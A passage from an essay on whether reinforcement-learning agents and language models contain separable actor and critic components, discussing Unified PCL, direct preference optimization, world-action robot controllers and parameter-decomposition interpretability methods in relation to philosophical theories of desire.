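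The total raises the score of the action that did better than expected, as Q-learning does. Schulman and colleagues proved more generally that if the agent acts on the policy its scores define, the gradient of the squared error in entropy-regularized Q-learning is the sum of an actor's gradient and a critic's. They also built a Q-learning method that closely matched the learning of A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, on Atari games.

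This makes the training-function criterion hard to apply. Mathematically, one could say either that a single error trains the scores, so they have one function, or that the error is the sum of two errors, so they have both functions. But Nachum and colleagues found that it helped to give the two parts different step sizes, and in some of the settings they tried, the value's step was a tenth of the policy's. In the example, that ratio would change the scores by −0.024 and +0.034, and the update would no longer be Q-learning. An engineer can therefore adjust how much each role contributes to training, even though both roles use the same scores.

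The two parts still interfere with each other. The correction through the value raises the second score more than the first, so it also makes the second action more likely. The correction through the policy slightly raises V. In the two-unit network, training the critic had a similar side effect on the actor.

Nachum and colleagues say that in the unified design "the policy (actor) is not distinct from the values (critic)". They compared it with ordinary PCL on a decision tree 20 levels deep and on tasks such as copying a string of characters and adding numbers in base three. The unified agent did slightly worse on the simpler tasks and as well or better on the harder ones.

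The decision tree shows why the two models can be merged with little loss. At each fork, ordinary PCL stores two numbers for the policy and one for the value, while Unified PCL stores only two in total. Two are enough because a policy over two actions depends only on the difference between their scores. Ordinary PCL doesn't use the scores' common level, and Unified PCL uses it for the value. The actor and critic are therefore the same two numbers, but adding the same amount to both changes the value without changing the policy. They also differ by the output-use criterion, because the agent samples actions from the policy, while the training program uses the value to calculate the gap.

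### Direct preference optimization

A similar formula gave language model developers a way to train on human preferences without a reward model or a critic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as one action. If training rewards the model and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

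Here β plays the part of the temperature, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it in practice. The standard model of human preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred, and train the policy directly to make those preferences probable.

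Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.02 each. Training changes these to 0.04 and 0.01. The implied rewards, leaving out Z(x), are log 2 = 0.69 and log ½ = −0.69. They differ by 1.39, which corresponds to an 80 percent chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the people in the data preferred it more than 80 percent of the time, training would widen the gap.

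The paper that introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting.

The policy determines how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but not how good either one is. This is because adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither which answers people should prefer nor which policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent, and their formula selects one reward from each equivalent group.

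### Reading a language model's logits as action values

A year later, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to single tokens. A language model's head gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and the formula for π\* above turns the logits into probabilities. The logits can therefore be read as action values, and V can be calculated from them. The paper argues that every language model, read this way, is optimal for some reward function.

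The reward for a token can be found by taking the token's logit and subtracting both β log π_ref for the token and the V of the resulting text. If the token ends the answer, there is no V to subtract. This works because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. It doesn't work in general when actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot arm.

The claim holds even for a network with random weights, which makes it less impressive than it sounds. Such a network produces nonsense, and the calculation returns a reward function that favours that nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved". They see the practical problem as training a model so that the implied reward matches what people want.

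They also point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the policy unchanged but changes the action values and rewards. Suppose an unfinished answer has two possible last tokens, with logits of 1 and 2, and β is 1. The unfinished answer then has a value of 2.313. If the logits were 6 and 7, its value would be 7.313, the last token's implied reward would be 5 higher, and the previous token's would be 5 lower. Each complete answer would still have the same probability and total reward.

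The policy does not determine how good a half-written answer is, which is what a critic estimates. The logits in any actual network have a definite overall level, but ordinary training does not constrain it.

Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that the determined part is useful. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implied rewards of a model trained by direct preference optimization identified the false words, although the training data had compared only whole answers. This is a single example, which they describe as qualitative.

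A second test used a search that kept the five most probable partial answers at each point instead of sampling one token at a time. Under the theory, this amounts to a search guided by reward and value, because the values of intermediate states cancel along a path. The search raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15 percent. Keeping more candidates made the summaries very long and reduced the benefit.

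### When a calculable quantity is part of the system

As with read-outs from a language model's trunk, being able to calculate a quantity from an agent's output does not show that the quantity exists inside the agent. Economists can describe any sufficiently consistent shopper as maximizing a utility function, but many regard the function as a summary of the shopper's choices, not as something in the shopper's head.

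A stricter test is whether changing the quantity would change anything else. The value of a Unified PCL agent passes this test during training. If an engineer added 5 to both scores at one state, the two sides of the consistency equation would no longer match, and training would push the scores back down. By contrast, adding 5 to all of a language model's logits would change neither its text nor the loss in direct preference optimization.

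Logits can represent value if developers train them to. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a form of Q-learning that trains the logits to match the rewards for finding a path through a network of points, with a penalty for each impossible step. This is unusual because learning values is very different from learning to predict text and, according to *Q-SFT* (2024), normally requires changes to the model, such as adding value heads. Two models could therefore have identical policies even if the absolute level of the logits is meaningful in only one of them.

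The implied reward in direct preference optimization is a mixed case. Differences in this reward drive the training, so they are more than an outsider's summary. But calculating the reward requires the reference model as well as the trained one, so a release containing only the trained model is not enough. The same final policy would imply a reward of zero for both answers if the reference model had also given them probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01.

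Even Unified PCL's value is calculated by the training program, outside the network. Once training stops, adding 5 to every score makes no difference in Unified PCL either. Only the differences between the scores are still used, and they determine how strongly the agent favours one action over another.

That may be enough for the action-based theory of desire, which concerns what an agent is disposed to do. An agent with scores of −9 and −8 chooses exactly as one with scores of 1 and 2 does, but a person choosing between two awful meals is in a different position from a person choosing between two good ones. For the pleasure-based theory, at least, we would also want to know which position the agent is in, and we can't learn that from its policy.

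### One model for actions, predictions and values

In some robot controllers built in 2026, one network also supplies the world model. Their outputs have the same format, but the value is no longer calculated from action scores. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), by NVIDIA and Stanford researchers, describes one such controller, built from a video generator with about 2 billion weights. The generator works by *diffusion*, which means it learns to remove random noise from a compressed video and can then turn pure noise into a new one.

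The researchers put the robot's actions and values into the video as extra frames, without changing the network's design. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has eleven frames. The first is blank, and the rest hold the robot's current joint positions and camera images, a short series of actions, the predicted joint positions and images, and the value of the predicted state, in that order. The value is a single number, so the program copies it to fill a frame. The program reads a value the network has generated by averaging the frame.

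In each training example, some frames are clean and the rest have added noise, which the network must remove. The choice of clean frames determines which function the example trains.

| Function | Clean frames | Frames to restore | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Current state | Actions, next state, value | 50% |
| World model | Current state, actions | Next state, value | 25% |
| Value function | Current state, actions, next state | Value | 25% |

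The target actions come from human demonstrations, and the target value comes from the outcome of the recorded attempt. All three kinds of example change the same weights, and none of the functions has its own head. The training-function criterion can still distinguish the functions, because each has its own inputs and targets. But it can no longer assign each function to a part of the network, as it could when each had a head that received its own error.

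The controller can run in two ways. In the direct mode, it generates all the frames together, sends the actions to the robot and discards the rest. By the output-use criterion, the value frame is then not part of a critic. But if the frames can influence one another during denoising, as they do in most video generators, the partly denoised value frame could still alter the actions before the controller discards it.

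In the planning mode, the controller generates eight candidate action sequences. For each one, it predicts the next state three times and estimates the value of each prediction five times. It then combines these fifteen values and carries out the sequence with the best result. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks with a real robot, one of which was putting a sweet into a resealable bag. Each decision took about five seconds with planning, compared with one second without it.

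The researchers use two copies of the network when the robot plans. The original proposes actions, and the second copy predicts and evaluates their results. The second copy was trained further on 648 recorded attempts, mostly to improve those two functions. By the separate-parts criterion, the actor is therefore distinct from the critic during planning, but the critic and the world model are still one component. Both copies began with the same weights, so the separation comes from further training, as it does when developers copy a language model to make a critic.

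The meaning of the value frame also depends on what is hidden during training. If the current state and the actions are hidden, the frame gives the value of the predicted state. If the predicted state is hidden instead, the frame gives the value of the actions, and the agent can plan without a world model. The first version worked better. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a similar procedure for an agent that plays text games. The policy suggests several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and a critic values each prediction. This derives an action's value from a state's value, the reverse of Unified PCL.

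Cosmos Policy tests how much the functions help one another by removing parts of the training and evaluating the direct mode on 24 simulated kitchen tasks.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 67.1% |
| Without value examples | 66.6% |
| Also without world-model examples | 64.0% |
| Also without values in policy examples | 62.5% |
| Also without next states in policy examples | 44.4% |

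Learning to predict the next state clearly improved the policy, even though the robot never used the predictions. Learning values mattered much less. With 3,600 trials per version, chance alone could explain the half-point fall in the second row and perhaps the 1.5-point fall in the fourth.

### Models that generate actions and predictions without values

Most of the related systems have no value output. *LDA-1B* (2026) builds on Unified World Models, which adds separate amounts of noise to actions and future images. If the actions are clean and the future images are noise, the network predicts what the actions will lead to. If the current and future images are clean and the actions are noise, it infers the actions between them. It can also act as a policy or predict a video without being given the actions.

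*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the general idea as learning the joint probability of actions and observations. Suppose a model has learned these probabilities from people making coffee:

| | Good coffee | Poor coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Grinds beans | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Uses the jar | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This table splits into a policy that grinds half the time and a world model that gives an 80 percent chance of good coffee after grinding. It also splits into a forecast that half the cups will be good and a rule that gives an 80 percent chance of grinding when the coffee will be good. Both pairs produce the same table, so the table alone doesn't show whether the system contains an actor and a world model. How the program generates its outputs can settle that, for example if it always picks the action first.

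Even the 80 percent may not be what a world model should predict. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that a model trained by watching others does not necessarily predict what would happen if one intervened. If the people in the data ground beans only when the beans were fresh, an agent that always grinds will get good coffee less often than the model predicts. The training data for *OpenWAM* (2026) therefore include transitions for actions that were not demonstrated. A single network trained to act, to predict and to infer actions was less accurate on such transitions than networks trained only for those predictions, and less successful as a policy than versions trained mainly to act.

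The same paper on capability separation distinguishes two ways of using these models. A system can generate a likely future and read off the corresponding action, or it can predict the results of several actions and score them. The first method needs no critic, because the people in the data already chose the actions. A robot controlled this way may reliably make good coffee without needing a component that rates good coffee above poor coffee.

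## Decomposing a network without reference to its heads

In the agents described so far, a head counts as the critic because a designer connected it to an error about reward. If the actor and critic are real components and not just names for a network's outputs, someone might be able to find them in the weights without knowing the designer's labels.

Since 2025, researchers have tried to find a network's parts automatically with a family of methods called *parameter decomposition*. These methods try to split the network's weights into a sum of pieces so that, for any one input, all but a few pieces can be removed without changing the output.

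### Pieces that add up to the weights

The critic that valued juice and warmth computed 10j + 4k, where j and k record whether a room contains each. Its weights are (10, 4), which one can write as a sum in many ways, including

(10, 4) = (10, 0) + (0, 4) and
(10, 4) = (7, 7) + (3, −3).

Suppose every room contains either juice or warmth but never both, and the weights for juice and warmth are (10, 4). If the weights are split into (10, 0) and (0, 4), a room with juice needs only (10, 0), because (0, 4) contributes nothing there. If they are split into (7, 7) and (3, −3), every room needs both pieces, since 7 + 3 = 10 for juice and 7 − 3 = 4 for warmth. A method that penalizes using more pieces per input will therefore reject the second split. But leaving the weights whole also uses only one piece per input, so the method must penalize complex pieces too.

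Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose splitting a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed for each input. A piece can be spread over many neurons and layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across several layers, they expect a single piece to contain it, and removing that piece should affect only inputs for which the network uses the fact. Such a piece would be the sort of hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their critics had given no reason to expect.

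### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues' method is *attribution-based*. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to the output. It keeps the k pieces with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and adjusts the pieces to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces;
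- the difference between the original output and the output from the k pieces;
- a penalty that grows with the number of independent directions a piece reads and writes.

One test used a network that receives five numbers, most of them usually zero, compresses them into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Only the weights attached to non-zero numbers matter for a given input, so the network naturally divides into five pieces, one per number. The method found all five, though each was about 10 percent too small. Standard ways of factoring a matrix would have found at most two pieces, because the network has only two hidden units.

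The method is expensive, because each piece takes as much memory as the whole network, and its results depend heavily on k, which the user has to guess. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems. Each of their pieces reads a single direction in a layer's input and writes a single direction in its output. A small extra network predicts the piece's *causal importance*, g, for each input, where 1 means that the piece must stay and 0 means that it can go. During training, the program multiplies the piece by

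m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with an importance of 0 may keep any fraction of it. The loss penalizes changes in the output under this random damage, both across the whole network and one layer at a time. It also penalizes high importance and any mismatch with the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds a version of the damage test without randomness, because the random version gives a noisy training signal.

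The two methods gave different results for a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both divided the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. The attribution-based method also divided the weights leading out into about 100 pieces. The stochastic method divided them into 50, but the network used these together, so the method's developers count them as a single component. They think the attribution-based method produced about 100 pieces because of a poor choice of k.

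In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. This version still damages the supposedly unimportant pieces at random, but it also searches for the most harmful way to damage them, which makes it *adversarial*. A leftover piece in each matrix makes up any difference from the original weights, and training keeps it small.

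The adversarial version also penalizes pieces that the network uses often. It multiplies the penalty for each use by log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of uses in the batch. Suppose the batch has eight rooms, four with juice and four with warmth. If the weights (10, 4) are left whole, they form one piece with eight uses and a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4. The pieces (10, 0) and (0, 4) have four uses each and a total penalty of 8 × log₂ 5 = 18.6, so the method splits the weights. If all eight rooms contained both juice and warmth, the two pieces would have a total penalty of 16 × log₂ 9 = 50.7, and the method would leave the weights whole. Whether the two desires have separate pieces therefore depends on the rooms in the data as well as on the weights.

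| | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the weights | Penalty on mismatch | Penalty on mismatch | Exact, with a small leftover piece |
| Few pieces per input | Keeps the top k | Penalty on importance | Penalty on importance |
| Test of unneeded pieces | Removes all of them at once | Random damage | Random and worst-case damage |
| Simplicity | Penalty on the number of directions | One direction in, one out | The same, plus a penalty on frequent use |
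| Largest network in the original paper | Toy network with two blocks | Toy network with three blocks | Language model with 67 million weights |

The adversarial method divided the language model's 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. Bushnaq and colleagues could change how the model predicted emoticons by editing one piece, though they chose this task because it seemed to involve few pieces.

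The decomposition is far from exact. With only the pieces that had some importance for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. Removing the wrong combination of pieces that the method labels unnecessary can also ruin the output. The search for harmful combinations changed the output by 0.83 after 20 steps, measured by the same D_KL as before, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. Deleting all the decomposed weights changes it by 67.2.

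### Sorting the pieces of a shared trunk

Parameter decomposition suggests a test for an agent with a shared trunk. An investigator would decompose the trunk and then estimate each piece's importance twice, once for preserving the policy and once for preserving the value. Some pieces might matter only for the policy, some only for the value, and some for both. In Ninja, a piece that detects the background colour would ideally matter only for the value, while a piece that detects bombs might matter for both.

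Bushnaq and colleagues already have a procedure for this kind of sorting. They start from the pieces that matter for the language model's full output and look for the smallest set that preserves one aspect of it, such as the probability of a particular word at a particular point. The same procedure could look for the smallest set that preserves an agent's policy while ignoring its value, or the reverse. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that recovers only the pieces that process a chosen subset of the data, which would reduce the computation required.

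*Weight masking* is an older, simpler version of the test. The investigator trains a mask that switches off individual weights while preserving one ability. Braun and colleagues cite a 2021 example by Csordás and colleagues. For a shared agent, one could train one mask to preserve the policy and another to preserve the value, then count the weights that both keep. In the two-unit network, the policy mask would keep only w₁ and the value mask both weights.

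The result of masking depends on the choice of units, however. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, the trunk has only one non-zero weight, and both outputs depend on it. Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that the parts found by masking correspond to real mechanisms, because a network that works with some weights switched off completely may fail when they are only partly switched off.

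The papers above decompose toy networks and language models, not reinforcement learning agents, but the two-unit network is simple enough to test by hand. Its trunk weights are (1, 1), and the actor and critic read the trunk's output with weights (2, 0) and (1, 2). Here are three ways to divide the trunk:

| Pieces | Needed for the policy | Needed for the value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
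| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1, −0.5) and (0, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 1.5) |

In every row, the pieces add up to the original weights, and removing all or part of an unneeded piece leaves the output unchanged. For example, when x = 1, the piece (1, −0.5) contributes 2 to the logit and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 to the value. Yet the actor and critic use exactly the same piece of the trunk in the first row, overlap in the second, and share nothing in the third.

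If the pieces have to preserve both outputs together, the preference for few pieces favours the first row, which needs only one per observation. If we count the pieces for the policy and the value separately, the first and third rows tie at two, and the second needs three. The penalty on frequent use would then favour the third row. With eight observations, the single piece in the first row would have 16 uses and a penalty of 16 × log₂ 17 = 65.4, while the two pieces in the third would have eight uses each and a total penalty of 50.7. Whether the actor and critic share the whole trunk or none of it therefore depends on how the investigator counts the pieces.

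In a larger agent, some pieces would matter for only some observations, which would give the method more information for separating them. This would help separate juice from warmth more than the actor from the critic. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a modular network has parts that do different things on different inputs, but a shared agent computes both its policy and value for every observation, so the timing of their use gives no reason to separate them.

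Parameter decomposition can thus supply candidate pieces without the designer's labels, but the investigator still needs the heads to sort those pieces into an actor and a critic. The result can still be informative, since sorting the pieces by head doesn't mean the investigator invented them. But because the sorting relies on the heads, the test needs a control. One could place the two trunks of a decoupled agent side by side in one wide trunk, where the heads depend on no common pieces. If the method found many common pieces even there, finding them in a shared agent would be weak evidence that its actor and critic overlap.

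### Many explanations for one small network

The two-unit network has several decompositions because it is so simple, and more complicated networks might be less ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are at least two ways to do this. One is to compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both results are true. Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

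| A, B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers look for neurons whose activity corresponds to the algorithm's intermediate steps, then swap that activity between inputs. Suppose the algorithm computes XOR by checking that both "A or B" and "not both" are true, and some neurons seem to represent "not both". On the input (1, 1), "not both" should be 0, so the final answer should be 0. If researchers replace those neurons' activity with their activity on (0, 0), "not both" becomes 1. Since "A or B" is still 1, the network should answer 1. The algorithm matches the network perfectly if the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after every swap.

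Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on its own without error.

The 85 parts don't necessarily conflict, because a network can contain more than one part that is sufficient to produce the same behaviour. The two algorithms are harder to reconcile, because Méloux and colleagues applied the same standard of explanation to the same behaviour in both cases. The network might contain both algorithms in different neurons, but then it would be wrong to say that it computes XOR in one way and not the other.

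The result also depends on how freely researchers may match neural activity to an algorithm's steps. Suppose a hidden layer has a different pattern of activity for each of the four inputs. If we may interpret each pattern as 0 or 1 however we like, we can read any column of the table from that layer. Swapping activity rules out some of these interpretations, but we can still construct one flexible enough to fit the results of the swaps. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made an extreme version of this argument, claiming that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer.

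Larger networks do not obviously decompose better. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model again from a different random starting point, then matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from the other. The average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where identical pieces score 1. This is far above the 0.012 they got before any training, so the runs had something in common, but most pieces had no close counterpart. The researchers aren't sure how much this matters. They suspect there may be many equally good sets of pieces, because neural networks tend to have many ways of storing the same solution.

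### Whether there is one true decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of "the One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the right way to divide up life. A neuron firing can be a single step in one explanation and, in another, a whole mechanism of ion channels opening and closing. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change a network, and that the most useful one may depend on whether we want to control the network's outputs or detect deception.

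The biological examples support only part of this conclusion. Descriptions of an organ and its cells fit together because the cells make up the organ. The two XOR algorithms, like the rows of the trunk table, instead divide the same thing at the same level, and sometimes for the same purpose. Someone could accept that organs and cells are equally real and still think there is only one correct way to divide a body into organs.

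Others respond to the ambiguity by adding constraints. Two networks can behave identically for different reasons, so Braun and colleagues require the pieces to add up to the network's own weights. This rules out an explanation that gets the outputs right but has nothing to do with those weights. Bushnaq and colleagues show that this constraint isn't enough. One could invent a separate piece for every input that produces the right output for that input alone, then add one more piece to make the total equal the original weights. The result would be a lookup table that still gives the right outputs when we remove all the unneeded pieces together, but fails when we remove them in other combinations. This is why the stochastic and adversarial methods test many ways of removing pieces.

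Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, think that weights alone allow too many possible decompositions, so they add the network's activity as a constraint. Their method learns features, which are recurring patterns in that activity, and ties each piece of a weight matrix to one feature that it reads or writes. To test whether the pieces had recognizable roles, they gave a language model four passages that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent, no better than guessing, for pieces from the adversarial method. They also decomposed one matrix from a model with 8 billion weights, which is only a small part of that model.

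Pieces that are easier to interpret are not necessarily the only correct ones. The new constraint also conflicts with some of the old ones, since Cao and colleagues dropped earlier losses on the weights and on damage after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Constraints can also be too strict, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a test against every possible kind of damage could reject decompositions that seem plainly right. They suggest considering which pieces a researcher might realistically want to remove, and for which inputs. The standard then depends partly on the researcher's purpose, much as Williams and colleagues recommend.

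The constraints discussed here don't favour any row of the trunk table over the others. In each row, the pieces add up to the weights, and the decomposition survives every kind of damage to the unneeded pieces. Tying the pieces to patterns of activity doesn't help either, because the two units always have equal activity. Only a rule about how to count pieces favours one row, and it's hard to see why such a rule should determine what the agent's parts really are.

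### Whether the location of desire is a matter of choice

If there are several acceptable ways to divide a trunk, someone who locates an agent's desires in the critic can choose which part of the trunk belongs to those desires. In the first row of the trunk table, the desires share their whole part of the trunk with the actor, while in the third row they share none of it.

Pluralism makes this choice less arbitrary if different theories of desire have different aims. A decomposition suits the action-based theory if it helps explain what the agent does, and the reward theory if it helps explain how the agent learns. The two theories can then use different decompositions, just as a road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate. But pluralism doesn't resolve a disagreement between two people who both hold the reward theory and prefer different rows.

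They could say that a claim about location is true only if it holds on every acceptable decomposition. The value head would then belong to the critic and not the actor, because the heads are unchanged in all three rows. But "the critic has its own part of the trunk" would be neither true nor false. This matches the reading of the argument from sharing on which there is no fact about the realizer. Only claims about the trunk would be indeterminate, but the trunk contains most of the weights.

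The choice of decomposition can change which component a desire is assigned to, but it has less bearing on whether the agent has the desire at all. All three decompositions describe the same weights, so they imply the same actions, values and response to any shift in the trunk's output.

Pluralism is more uncomfortable for Schroeder, who leaves the nature of desire to science, than for someone who thinks that talk of desire is just useful for predicting behaviour. If several divisions of the trunk are equally good scientifically, we can't use science to determine which one contains the desire. Still, the temporal-difference error is the same however we divide the trunk. Under the reward theory, we can therefore identify what drives learning without choosing a decomposition, even if we can't determine exactly which of the trunk's weights belong to the desire.
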